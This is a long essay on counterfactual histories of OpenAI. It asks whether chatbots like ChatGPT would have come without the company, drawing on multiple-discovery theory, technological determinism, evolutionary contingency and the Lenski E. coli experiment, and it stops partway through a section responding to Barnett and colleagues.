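# Was modern AI inevitable? What counterfactual histories of OpenAI can and cannot show

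## What is being asked about a world without OpenAI

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. These are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next and can then write prose, produce computer code or answer questions. A group that included the investor Sam Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever announced the organisation on 11 December 2015. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors. OpenAI worked on other projects before chatbots. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman picks out three results from 2017: a program that played the video game Dota, a language model that had learned to track sentiment,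 and a method for training AI systems on human preferences. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* dates GPT-2 to 2019, GPT-3 to 2020 and ChatGPT to November 2022. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation.

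The case for founding OpenAI rested from the start on a judgment about what would happen without it. The founders saw Google as their rival. Almost two years before OpenAI was founded, Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general machine intelligence (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014), for a reported $400 million to $500 million (Kopytoff, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, 2014). Musk had tried and failed to block the sale. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. His email is in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation of emails released in the later lawsuit between the two men.

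Most people who ask the question today have ChatGPT in mind. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes the release as the accidental start of an arms race, in which Google declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Mark Beccue, an industry analyst interviewed by TechTarget, went further and said that language models would not have taken off without the chat interface. If that is right, one small organisation redirected an industry. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design that the GPT models use, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT. People who make that point tend to conclude that OpenAI changed little except the name on the product. The answer affects who deserves credit and blame, and whether "someone else would have done it anyway" is a valid excuse.

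### Four questions

The question "Would AI have turned out the same without OpenAI?" combines four questions: whether the technology would have arrived at all, when it would have arrived, what form it would have taken, and which people and firms would have built and controlled it. Its form might have been a chatbot open to anyone, for example, or a feature inside a search engine.

Altman's remarks show why these questions should be kept separate. In 2015 he thought that AI was almost certain to come. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had reached its position "against all reasonable odds". These views are compatible, since the arrival of AI may have been almost certain and OpenAI's part in it unlikely.

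The telephone is a fuller example, and its outcome is long settled. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech by wire. The first was a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and an amateur inventor. Hours later came a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in development, from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of electrical equipment. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) traces the work that led both men to that day. Both had set out to build a telegraph that could carry many messages at once over a single wire, and both realized that a current able to carry several tones might also carry a voice. Both described a transmitter in which the voice moved a wire up and down in a liquid, which varied the electrical resistance and so the current.

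Would the telephone have come without Bell? Very probably. Gray had worked out a transmitter, and he already had a receiver to go with it. (He also knew that Bell was working on speech, and each man suspected the other of spying, so the two lines of work were not sealed off from each other.)

It is harder to say when the telephone would have arrived without Bell. The few hours between the two filings are a poor estimate of the delay, because the filings date only the idea, and Gray did not think much of it. In October 1875 he told his patent attorney that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. When he learned that Bell's application had arrived first, his attorney and his financial backer both advised against a contest, and he dropped the matter. In June 1876 he watched Bell demonstrate a telephone and still expected little business to come of it. Gray might have persisted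 if he had had the field to himself, but given his record up to then, it is far from clear that he would have had telephones on sale in 1877, when Bell's first commercial instruments appeared.

Those instruments were improved versions of a device Bell had tried in 1875, in which the voice shook a reed near an electromagnet and generated the current directly. They did not use the liquid transmitter that both men had described. Gray's caveat did not include the electromagnetic transmitter, so an industry that grew from his design might well have started with different hardware.

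Lawyers did much to settle who controlled the telephone. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) recounts a quarrel in January 1879, on the eve of the first telephone trial. Bell wanted to rest his case on the claims in his patent that covered a continuously varying current. His attorney, Chauncey Smith, insisted on the fifth claim, which applied the method to transmitting "vocal or other sounds". Smith prevailed, and American courts read the fifth claim as covering every form of telephone, which gave Bell's company a legal monopoly. Other countries read the patent more narrowly, and a leading British electrical journal called the American reading preposterous. Who controlled the telephone then affected the form it took. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, had backed rival claims by Gray and Thomas Edison before it settled with Bell and left the business. In Broadband Breakfast's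 *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires*, Beauchamp says that this exit let the telephone develop as a technology in its own right.

A person could therefore believe that the telephone was inevitable, that its date was uncertain by some years, that its first design was Bell's own, and that its American owners owed their position to a lawyer's choice of argument. The first claim does not support the other three.

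### Antecedents, prerequisites and backup causes

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently, such as "Without OpenAI, the public would have had a good chatbot by 2024." The supposed change to the past, here that OpenAI was never founded, is called the antecedent.

Much depends on what else we assume about a world in which OpenAI is never founded. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, as did Dario Amodei, who joined in 2016 and later led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Without OpenAI, they might have stayed at Google or started another laboratory. Readers who commented on the *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* disagree about whether a similar laboratory would have appeared anyway. One argues that history could easily have gone differently, since Musk backed OpenAI after falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over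 the dangers of AI, and clearer communication between the two might have prevented the quarrel. Another replies that Musk would probably have found a different reason to step in. If the second commenter is right, a world without the quarrel still has a laboratory much like OpenAI, perhaps under another name. Anyone who supposes that OpenAI was never founded therefore has to specify whether that laboratory is missing too.

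A prerequisite is something that must exist before anyone can build the technology. Computing power is the standard example for AI. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and to Greg Brockman, another founder, that fast enough computers were "a necessary ingredient" and that slow ones might explain every past failure. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had the hardware. OpenAI (2024) published this email along with one from February 2016, in which he wrote that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. If progress depends mainly on hardware that many firms can buy, any one laboratory is easier to replace than if it depends on ideas that only a few people are likely to have. The 2017 email was also a request for money to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, so Sutskever had a reason to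 stress hardware.

A backup cause would have produced an outcome if the actual cause had been absent, whereas a prerequisite only makes the outcome possible. Google is the usual candidate for a backup cause of ChatGPT. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, recalls in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that everyone at Google had tried LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released. He says about half of them thought it would never be safe, while the other half saw it as the future of search. Fortune (2023) reports that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a similar writing assistant from Google before ChatGPT came out and soon decided it was of little use to him. Google had much of the technology but no agreement on releasing it, so it is a strong backup cause for the arrival of chatbots but a weaker one for their arrival in 2022.

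A backup cause also has to operate in a world where the actual cause is missing. By 2022, Google had spent seven years alongside OpenAI, and some of what it built in that time may have been a response to OpenAI's work. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, was founded in 2021 by seven people who had left OpenAI, so we can't simply assume it would exist if OpenAI never had.

### Counterfactual delay

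The question of when allows a more exact statement. The counterfactual delay due to a group is the expected arrival date of a technology without the group, minus the expected arrival date with it:

D = E[arrival without the group] − E[arrival with it]

E stands for the expected value, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that at the end of 2015 the expected date for a popular chatbot was the start of 2023 with OpenAI in the world and the start of 2025 without it. Then D is two years. A positive value means that OpenAI brought the technology forward. If D is zero, OpenAI made no difference to the expected date, though it may still have changed the form of the technology or who owned it. A negative value means that the technology would have come sooner without OpenAI. This could happen if, for example, a laboratory hired researchers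 away from a rival that would have made faster use of them, or alarmed a government into restricting the whole field.

Both terms are expectations, including the one for the actual world. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but a failed training run or a nervous executive could have delayed it. Replacing the second term with the actual date would count good or bad luck as part of OpenAI's effect.

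The formula also assumes that the technology eventually arrives. If there is some chance that it never arrives without the group, the average arrival date is no longer finite. One can then state that chance separately and average over the cases where the technology does arrive, or compare the dates by which arrival becomes more likely than not, provided there is such a date in both worlds.

D is always specific to a milestone. A group might bring the first popular chatbot forward by two years but a much more capable system by only a month, because the later system depends on something else, such as better chips. "OpenAI sped up AI by two years" is therefore not a definite claim without a milestone. For a given milestone, D depends on how many other groups are working toward it and how quickly each is likely to succeed.

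### Inevitable from when?

How inevitable an outcome is from a given date depends on what share of the plausible courses of events from then on would lead to it. If nineteen out of twenty would, the outcome is close to inevitable, and if only half would, it is highly uncertain. An outcome is contingent to the degree that small changes in earlier events would have altered it, although theories of historical contingency differ on what that involves.

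The starting date matters just as much. In 1950 electronic computers were new and rare, and a machine that writes essays using a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples) was one distant possibility among many. By December 2015 the range of possibilities had narrowed a great deal. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had shown in 2012 how well a large neural network could recognise images after training on two graphics processors. Google had bought DeepMind, and OpenAI's founding announcement listed outstanding results in image recognition, translation and speech. But the transformer was still a year and a half away. Someone who starts from 2015 may therefore disagree with someone who starts from 2018 about whether GPT-3 was inevitable, and both may be right. Outcomes also don't always become more certain over time, because a war or a ban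 can make a likely outcome doubtful again.

The natural starting point for imagining a world without OpenAI is 2015, shortly before it was founded. One view is that other groups would have built much the same technology at about the same time, because the prerequisites were in place and strong competitors were already at work. A second view is that the course of AI depended on particular people, decisions and accidents, and could have been different if a few of them had changed. A third is that earlier developments had largely fixed the direction by 2015 but had left the date and the form open.

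## The case that the technology would have come anyway

The belief that AI would have arrived without OpenAI applies a much older view of inventors to one company. On that view, an inventor is whoever happens to be first to create something that existing knowledge has already made possible, and without that person, someone else would have created it. This is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops in a largely fixed order, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. The case for inevitability requires only the first claim.

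### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the article "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They had collected about 150 cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery or invention. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, Scheele and Priestley each discovered oxygen, and four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Such cases are called multiple discoveries, or multiples, and a discovery with only one known discoverer is called a singleton.

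Ogburn's explanation was that in every large population, the proportion of people able to invent stays about the same from one generation to the next, while the knowledge and tools they can draw on change. Nobody can build a machine with wheels before wheels exist, however badly they need one, and people wanted to stop babies from dying long before they had medicine that could do it. But once boats and steam engines exist, someone will very probably put a steam engine in a boat.

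Ogburn was less confident about dates. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, but that does not explain why it came when it did rather than ten years earlier. Ogburn thought that nobody could describe the conditions behind an invention fully enough to fix its date, and that "chance" was a name for the conditions left out. He may be right, but this assumes that a full description would leave nothing to chance, which his opponents deny. The list is also uneven as evidence about timing. It includes Kant and Laplace as independent authors of the same theory of how the solar system formed, 41 years apart, and for a principle of hydrostatics it pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries later. Pairs like these may show that a discovery was going to be made, but they hardly show when.

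In a 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes at length, the sociologist Robert K. Merton went beyond the list and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. He considered multiples the rule and thought singletons needed a special explanation.

Merton argued that a discovery made only once can still be a multiple, because when a result appears in print, everyone else working towards it stops and the historical record is left with one name. One of his arguments for this was that scientists care a great deal about priority, which makes sense only if they expect someone else to get there. John Hedley Brooke, in the *London Review of Books*, finds this argument among the more plausible. Merton also cited the chemist Henry Cavendish, who made many discoveries that remained unknown after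 his death. Publication could not have stopped anyone from working towards them, and other people made them again.

The Cavendish case is better evidence than a list of coincidences because it comes close to showing what happens when a discoverer is removed. But it concerns only one man, and it leaves open how long science had to wait. The argument about forestalling also has a weakness, because if every singleton may be a multiple that publication cut short, no singleton can count against the thesis. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that the thesis implies someone else would have found relativity if Einstein had died in childhood, but then objects that lists of examples show only that multiples are possible.

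Merton later stated the idea more carefully. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) holds that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition is easy to overlook. Even if knowledge and tools are available to everyone, a single new laboratory can change the number of people working on a problem, especially in a small field.

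Merton, the best-known defender of the view that discoveries are inevitable, allowed that individuals affect when they happen. In his 1961 paper he described a scientist of genius as equivalent to many lesser ones. Losing such a person would therefore delay a discovery but not prevent it.

### From discoveries to inventions

Merton wrote mainly about science. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes a similar case for technology, including inventions credited to famous individuals. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, criticises patent law for rewarding inventors on the assumption that few others could have done the same. He examines the steam engine, the telegraph, the light bulb, the aeroplane, television and many other inventions, and finds that in nearly every case several people were close to the same result. William Sawyer and Albon Man had patented an incandescent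 bulb before Edison improved on it, and Joseph Swan beat Edison in court in England. Edison contributed a better filament, made from bamboo, which later inventors soon replaced. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other at different companies. Noyce said that without his firm it would have arisen elsewhere very soon, as "an idea whose time had come".

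Lemley gives several reasons why inventors should reach the same invention at about the same time. A new demand or a sudden fall in the price of a component affects many of them at once. Most inventions are small steps that tend to follow from earlier ones. Physics and chemistry allow only certain designs to work. The more widely knowledge circulates, the more people can use it. The price of components is the most useful of these reasons for questions about dates, because inventors who could not have begun before a sudden fall in price are likely to finish at similar times.

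There are exceptions. Many of the singletons Lemley finds came from accidents, such as the mould that contaminated Alexander Fleming's bacteria and led to penicillin, but the photocopier did not. Large companies were looking for ways to copy documents with light-sensitive chemicals when Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, turned to static electricity instead. Some of the physics he needed had been in print for well over a century. By Lemley's account he was decades ahead of anyone else, so the prerequisites of a valuable machine can be available for a very long time while only one person puts them together.

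Lemley's standard is also looser than Merton's. He concludes that important inventions came from simultaneous work, many small improvements, or both. But a small improvement can have only one inventor. He counts the Wright brothers as support for his conclusion because they relied on decades of earlier work on wings, tails and gliders, although their method of steering by warping the wing was theirs alone. An invention's reliance on earlier work does not show that someone else was about to make the same addition.

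### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

These arguments consider inventions one at a time. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether the whole series had to come in the order it did. He began from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. If machines shape societies this way, it matters why machines appear in the order they do. Heilbroner believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society must pass through the hand-mill to reach the steam-mill, master steam before hydroelectric power, and live through the age of electricity before nuclear power. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, but he offered three pieces of evidence that he called suggestive.

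Heilbroner began with simultaneous invention. Inventors often arrive at the same idea, which would seldom happen if they drew their ideas at random from everything that might be possible. This suggests to him that they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. He added that inventions with the same purpose tend to come in clusters, and quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying. That example can also be used against his argument, since it suggests that there was more than one way to achieve the same result.

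Heilbroner next pointed to the absence of technological leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Most advances look like small extensions of what came before, "particularly in retrospect". That qualification matters because a historian who knows the outcome will pick out the steps that led to it, so almost any outcome would look gradual afterwards.

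Heilbroner's last piece of evidence was that technological progress is predictable. He thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, which would make little sense if inventions came at random. He did not think they could predict when each invention would arrive, and he cited a list of embarrassing failed predictions. This is the weakest of his three pieces of evidence, because scientists' willingness to predict shows little unless their past predictions were accurate.

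Heilbroner then gave two deeper reasons to expect technologies to appear in a certain order. The first is the stock of knowledge, since technology may lag behind what people know but can hardly run ahead of it. The second is material competence, or what the industry of the time can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine also required people who could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed because, in Heilbroner's phrase, it was "born too soon". A new machine also needs other industries that can supply it and adapt to it, and those depend on specialised labour and on capital that takes a long time to build up.

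Both constraints limit how early a technology can come, but not how late. Hero's toy predates the steam-mill by well over a thousand years. Metalworking accounts for much of that wait, but the argument doesn't imply that the engine had to follow promptly once the metalworking was good enough. Showing that a technology would have come at about the same date without its inventor requires a latest date as well as an earliest one.

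Heilbroner himself warned that reasoning about technical sequences is open to the charge of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of inferring that one event caused a later one merely from their order. The steam-mill followed the hand-mill in the only history we can observe, but this could have happened whether that order was necessary or just one of several possible orders. He therefore claimed only that a roughly ordered progression was plausible enough to deserve empirical study.

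Heilbroner also argued that the sequence of inventions depends on the society. Inventors in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. According to Heilbroner, technical change looks automatic mainly in societies organised to reward it, above all the market economies of the West since about 1700. On this view, "inevitable" means "inevitable where people are paid to look for it". A world without OpenAI would still have met that condition, since it would have had Google, venture capital and a market for software.

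### The tech tree

One way around the *post hoc* problem would be to find places where history ran more than once. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think they have found some. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join and help "accelerate the inevitable". Their obvious interest in the conclusion doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check the examples.

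Barnett and his co-authors argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop, and reject the popular image of a ship with a captain. In their view, people discover, rather than design, a "tech tree" in which each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on lens grinding.

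Simultaneous invention is again part of the evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Both are good examples. The telephone, which the essay presents as perhaps the most striking example, is a weaker one because Gray knew that Bell was working on the transmission of speech.

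The more original evidence comes from isolated civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero, currency, a hereditary nobility, professional armies and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as squid and octopuses. They conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem, and that societies find it sooner or later.

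For the claim about order, this is probably the best kind of evidence there is, since nobody in Mexico could have copied from Spain. But the same encounter is bad news for anyone who wants to extend the claim to dates. The Spanish came with ocean-going ships, steel and gunpowder, and the Aztecs had none of these. People in the Old World had been smelting iron for more than two thousand years. Two societies had converged on much the same basics and were still millennia apart on other things. (A missing laboratory is of course a far smaller disturbance than a missing continent, so this says little about how long a world without OpenAI would have had to wait.)

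There are also few such trials. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that distant civilizations developed independently, but Ogburn thought it had very probably been invented only once. He also thought that new culture came from borrowing much more often than from invention. Heilbroner similarly compared Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West, and found the parallel convincing only in broad outline.

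Étienne Fortier-Dubois (2025), in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes the beginnings of an actual tech tree, a chart he has built of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 connections between them. Its arrows run from earlier technologies to later ones and never form a loop, which makes it a directed acyclic graph. The idea comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, which critics accuse of making progress look linear and predetermined. Fortier-Dubois accepts the criticism but blames the problem mostly on what a playable game requires.

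However, not all of his arrows support Barnett and colleagues' argument for a fixed order, which requires showing that later inventions could not have existed without earlier ones. He draws an arrow whenever he finds an invention described as an improvement, an application or a consequence of an earlier one. Samuel Colt's revolver, for example, inspired an astronomer's "photographic revolver" in 1874, which inspired a camera in the shape of a gun, which probably inspired Edison's film camera. These arrows show where ideas came from, but cinema surely could have been invented without the handgun.

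The chart also contains a long delay. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older still, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. If technologies always appeared soon after they became possible, ancient Rome would have had hourglasses. Unmanned aircraft, by contrast, followed the Wright brothers' first flight within a few years. Barnett and colleagues claim only that technologies "routinely" emerge soon after they become possible, so one exception does not refute them. But when they apply the claim to a particular case, as they do with GPT-4, their argument depends heavily on the word "routinely". Fortier-Dubois does not believe that anyone can use his tree to work out the next big technology.

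### Attempts to hold technology back

One objection is that people have sometimes turned a technology down. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has gone ahead with human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job at a similar price. The proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit their spread.

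The essay also gives older examples. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. Their remaining claim is narrower than the one about the stream. They say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. AI may well be such a technology, since it promises gains in almost every kind of work.

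But the governments in these examples were trying to stop the spread of things that already existed, such as the press, the machines and the encryption software. With nuclear weapons, every country after the first knew that a bomb could be built. The examples show failures to contain an invention, but they are much weaker evidence that someone else would have made it if its inventors had not. They also leave room for delay, which the paper acknowledges when it says that barriers "only delay the inevitable".

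### The argument in premises

Put together, the strongest version of the argument for arrival looks like this:

1. A technology becomes possible when its prerequisites exist: the knowledge, the tools and the industry to make it.
2. Those prerequisites accumulate through the work of many people, and no single group is essential to them.
3. If the technology is valuable enough, many capable people will have a reason to try to build it.
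4. Nature allows few good solutions, so separate attempts tend to end in similar places.
5. Nobody can permanently stop every attempt at a technology that offers large, quick advantages and has no substitute.

If all five are true, the technology very probably arrives whichever group we remove. This is a strong argument, and most of the evidence in its favour supports one or other of these premises. But the conclusion that the technology arrives *at about the same date* needs three more:

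6. The prerequisites would have been ready at about the same time without the group.
7. At least one other group would have succeeded soon after they were ready.
8. The other groups would have worked about as fast if the missing group had never existed.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on premise 7. If the prerequisites are in place and one remaining team has a constant 5 per cent chance of success each year, it will almost certainly succeed eventually, but the average wait is twenty years. At 50 per cent, the average wait is two years. The first five premises can be true in both cases. A rival may be only months behind, as Noyce was behind Kilby, or there may be none, as with Carlson's photocopier.

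Premise 8 gets the least support from lists of multiples, because they record what the runner-up did in a world that contained the winner. Lemley suggests that inventors may work faster for fear of losing a patent to a competitor, though he thinks the historical support for this is uneven. Where this is true, removing one competitor would slow the others, so the invention would have come later than the runner-up's actual date. That date can also be too late an estimate, because the winner may have held others back. Lemley says the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits delayed better aircraft by more than a decade, so without the brothers, good aeroplanes might have come sooner even if the first flight came later.

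## The case that history could have taken another path

The clearest statement of the case against inevitability comes from evolutionary biologists, who have argued for decades about what would happen if the history of life ran again. Like both sides in the dispute over AI, they cannot rerun history to find out.

### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined going back to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting evolution run again. He called this replaying life's tape. He was thinking of the animals of the Burgess Shale, a deposit of Cambrian fossils more than 500 million years old. Many of them left no descendants, though *Pikaia*, an early relative of the vertebrates, may have. Gould thought survival had been more like a lottery than a contest won by the best adapted, so he expected a replay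 to lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", quite possibly one without human beings.

Gould described the replay in two ways. In some passages the tape restarts from exactly the same point, and in others someone first makes a small change. John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, explains in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that these involve two meanings of contingency. An outcome may be contingent because it is unpredictable, meaning the same starting point could have led to something else, or because it depends on a particular earlier state, so a different starting point would have led to something else.

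Beatty uses a marble at the bottom of a bowl to illustrate a case without such dependence. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so you can't tell from its position where it started. Whales, by contrast, still have traces of their history. Like fish, they have no legs, but they retain the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about science. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin, 2013) sets out the main positions. Andrew Pickering holds that twentieth-century physics could have been just as successful without the idea of quarks. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thinks that even intelligent aliens would arrive at our physical laws. Ian Hacking takes a middle position, that the questions scientists ask depend on history, but if a question can be answered by studying nature, its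 answer is more or less inevitable. If AI is like this, a laboratory could matter a great deal by asking a question its rivals had neglected, even though any of them would have got the same result by asking it.

Martin concludes that contingency is a "what" question rather than a "how much" question. People who believe in inevitability can accept that the United States might have built the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, and found the Higgs boson earlier than Europe did. The particle existed regardless of the politics that determined when and where it was found. Martin is right that we should first say what is contingent and on what, but the amount still matters, because a discovery could be delayed by six months or by thirty years.

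Yemima Ben-Menahem, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats contingency as a matter of degree. In *Historical contingency* (1997), she holds that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent it is. This separates necessity from causation. When a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, every movement has a cause, but its stopping point is necessary because a small push at the start wouldn't change it. This account doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic, a point that *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* also makes.

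### What contingency would mean for a laboratory

Suppose we could rerun the years after December 2015 many times, always with OpenAI present at the start, and the first popular chatbot appeared in 2019 in some runs and in 2030 in others. The date would be contingent in the sense that it was unpredictable. But OpenAI might still have made no difference, because the dates could vary just as widely in runs without it. To find out whether the date depended on OpenAI, we would have to compare the runs with it to the runs without it. Stories about lucky breaks and surprising successes inside OpenAI are therefore weaker evidence for its importance than they seem.

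Beatty's distinction also helps in deciding how to remove a laboratory from history. In the later essay *Replaying Life's Tape: No Miracles Required*, Beatty objects to versions of the thought experiment in which someone rewinds the tape, changes an event by hand and presses play, because the change has no cause, like a small miracle. He prefers to go back to a time when the event might or might not have happened and let things run. For OpenAI, that could mean starting in early 2015, before the founders had agreed to do anything together, and looking only at the runs in which they never do. In some of those runs Musk loses interest in AI, and in others he funds a different group. This gives a more honest answer than deleting OpenAI on the day of its announcement, which would leave its founders and a billion dollars in commitments in place.

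To apply Ben-Menahem's account, we need to know whether a small difference between two histories grows or shrinks over time. A difference that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, while one that halves every year shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. OpenAI's absence could have had either effect. Fewer impressive demonstrations might have attracted fewer investors, leading to less computing power and fewer demonstrations the next year. Or Google and other companies might have hired the same researchers and closed most of the gap. The difference could also have shrunk for one outcome and grown for another, with the technology ending up much the same but its ownership diverging more each year from what we know.

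### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould regretted that nobody could replay the tape. The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have come closest. They started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical cells, kept them in identical conditions and let them evolve. Every 500 generations they froze samples of each population, so that they could later thaw a sample and restart evolution from that point.

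The flasks contained plenty of citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Beatty reports that after 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use it. One had by generation 31,500, about 15 years into the experiment according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. The descendants of the first citrate users came to dominate their flask, but after 30 years theirs was still the only one of the twelve populations to have made the change. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, recall that Lenski at first believed all the populations were following the same path, and that this case changed his mind.

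The one population in twelve that evolved to use citrate may just have been lucky, getting a single, extremely rare mutation that would eventually turn up in every flask. Or it may already have had other mutations that made the last step possible, while the other eleven did not. To find out which, Zachary Blount, working with Lenski and others, thawed frozen ancestors of the successful population from before it could use citrate and let them evolve again many times. Citrate use evolved repeatedly, which suggests that something earlier in the population's history had prepared it for the change.

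*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a paper on *E. coli*, explains how history can matter in this way. Later changes depend on earlier ones when a mutation helps only in combination with certain earlier mutations, but not when every mutation has the same effect whatever came before it. The same reasoning applies to inventions that are useful only together.

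The experiment shows that a large reward does not guarantee quick success. Citrate was there from the first day, and a population that could use it would have had a rich source of food to itself, yet eleven populations went without it for decades. The experiment also shows how inevitability depends on the starting date. Citrate use was unlikely to evolve in the cells that Lenski began with, but much more likely in their descendants in one flask some 30,000 generations later. An observer would have had trouble saying when the odds changed, because nothing conspicuous happened until the citrate users appeared. Similarly, the most visible event in a history, such as the release of ChatGPT, need not be the one that the rest depended on.

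However, an outcome can depend on earlier steps and still be likely. Evolving populations can follow nearly the same course even though each step depends on the one before, as long as the earlier steps are likely. The title of a more recent study mentions both patterns: *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency*. Similarly, GPT-3's dependence on the transformer makes GPT-3 a historical accident only if the transformer was one.

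Companies also differ from flasks of bacteria in ways that favour convergence. Engineers read each other's papers and move between employers, so useful ideas can spread between companies in a way that useful mutations could not spread between Lenski's flasks. Engineers also usually know what they are trying to build, while mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. The experiment shows that identical starts and equal rewards can lead to different results, but its figure of one in twelve cannot be used to estimate the odds for a technology.

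In other cases evolution does repeat itself. *Replaying Life's Tape* describes research by Jonathan Losos and colleagues on *Anolis* lizards in Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet the same four types occur on all of them. Each island has, for example, a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a long-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, concludes from such evidence that individual mutations are unpredictable, but that some predictability can emerge at higher levels over long periods. Much the same may be true of AI. A machine that can hold a conversation is a type, as the twig lizard is, and may be far more predictable than ChatGPT in particular. But predictability over long periods gives little help in judging whether such a machine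 would have come in 2022 or 2027.

### Choices that incentives did not dictate

Luke Drago applies the argument to AI in *Technocalvinism* (2025), a reply to Barnett and colleagues. He compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before a person's birth whether to save or damn them. His main objection is that people who think a technology is coming anyway can use that belief as an excuse to build it without feeling responsible. Drago has a commercial interest of his own, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to help individual users compete with full automation.

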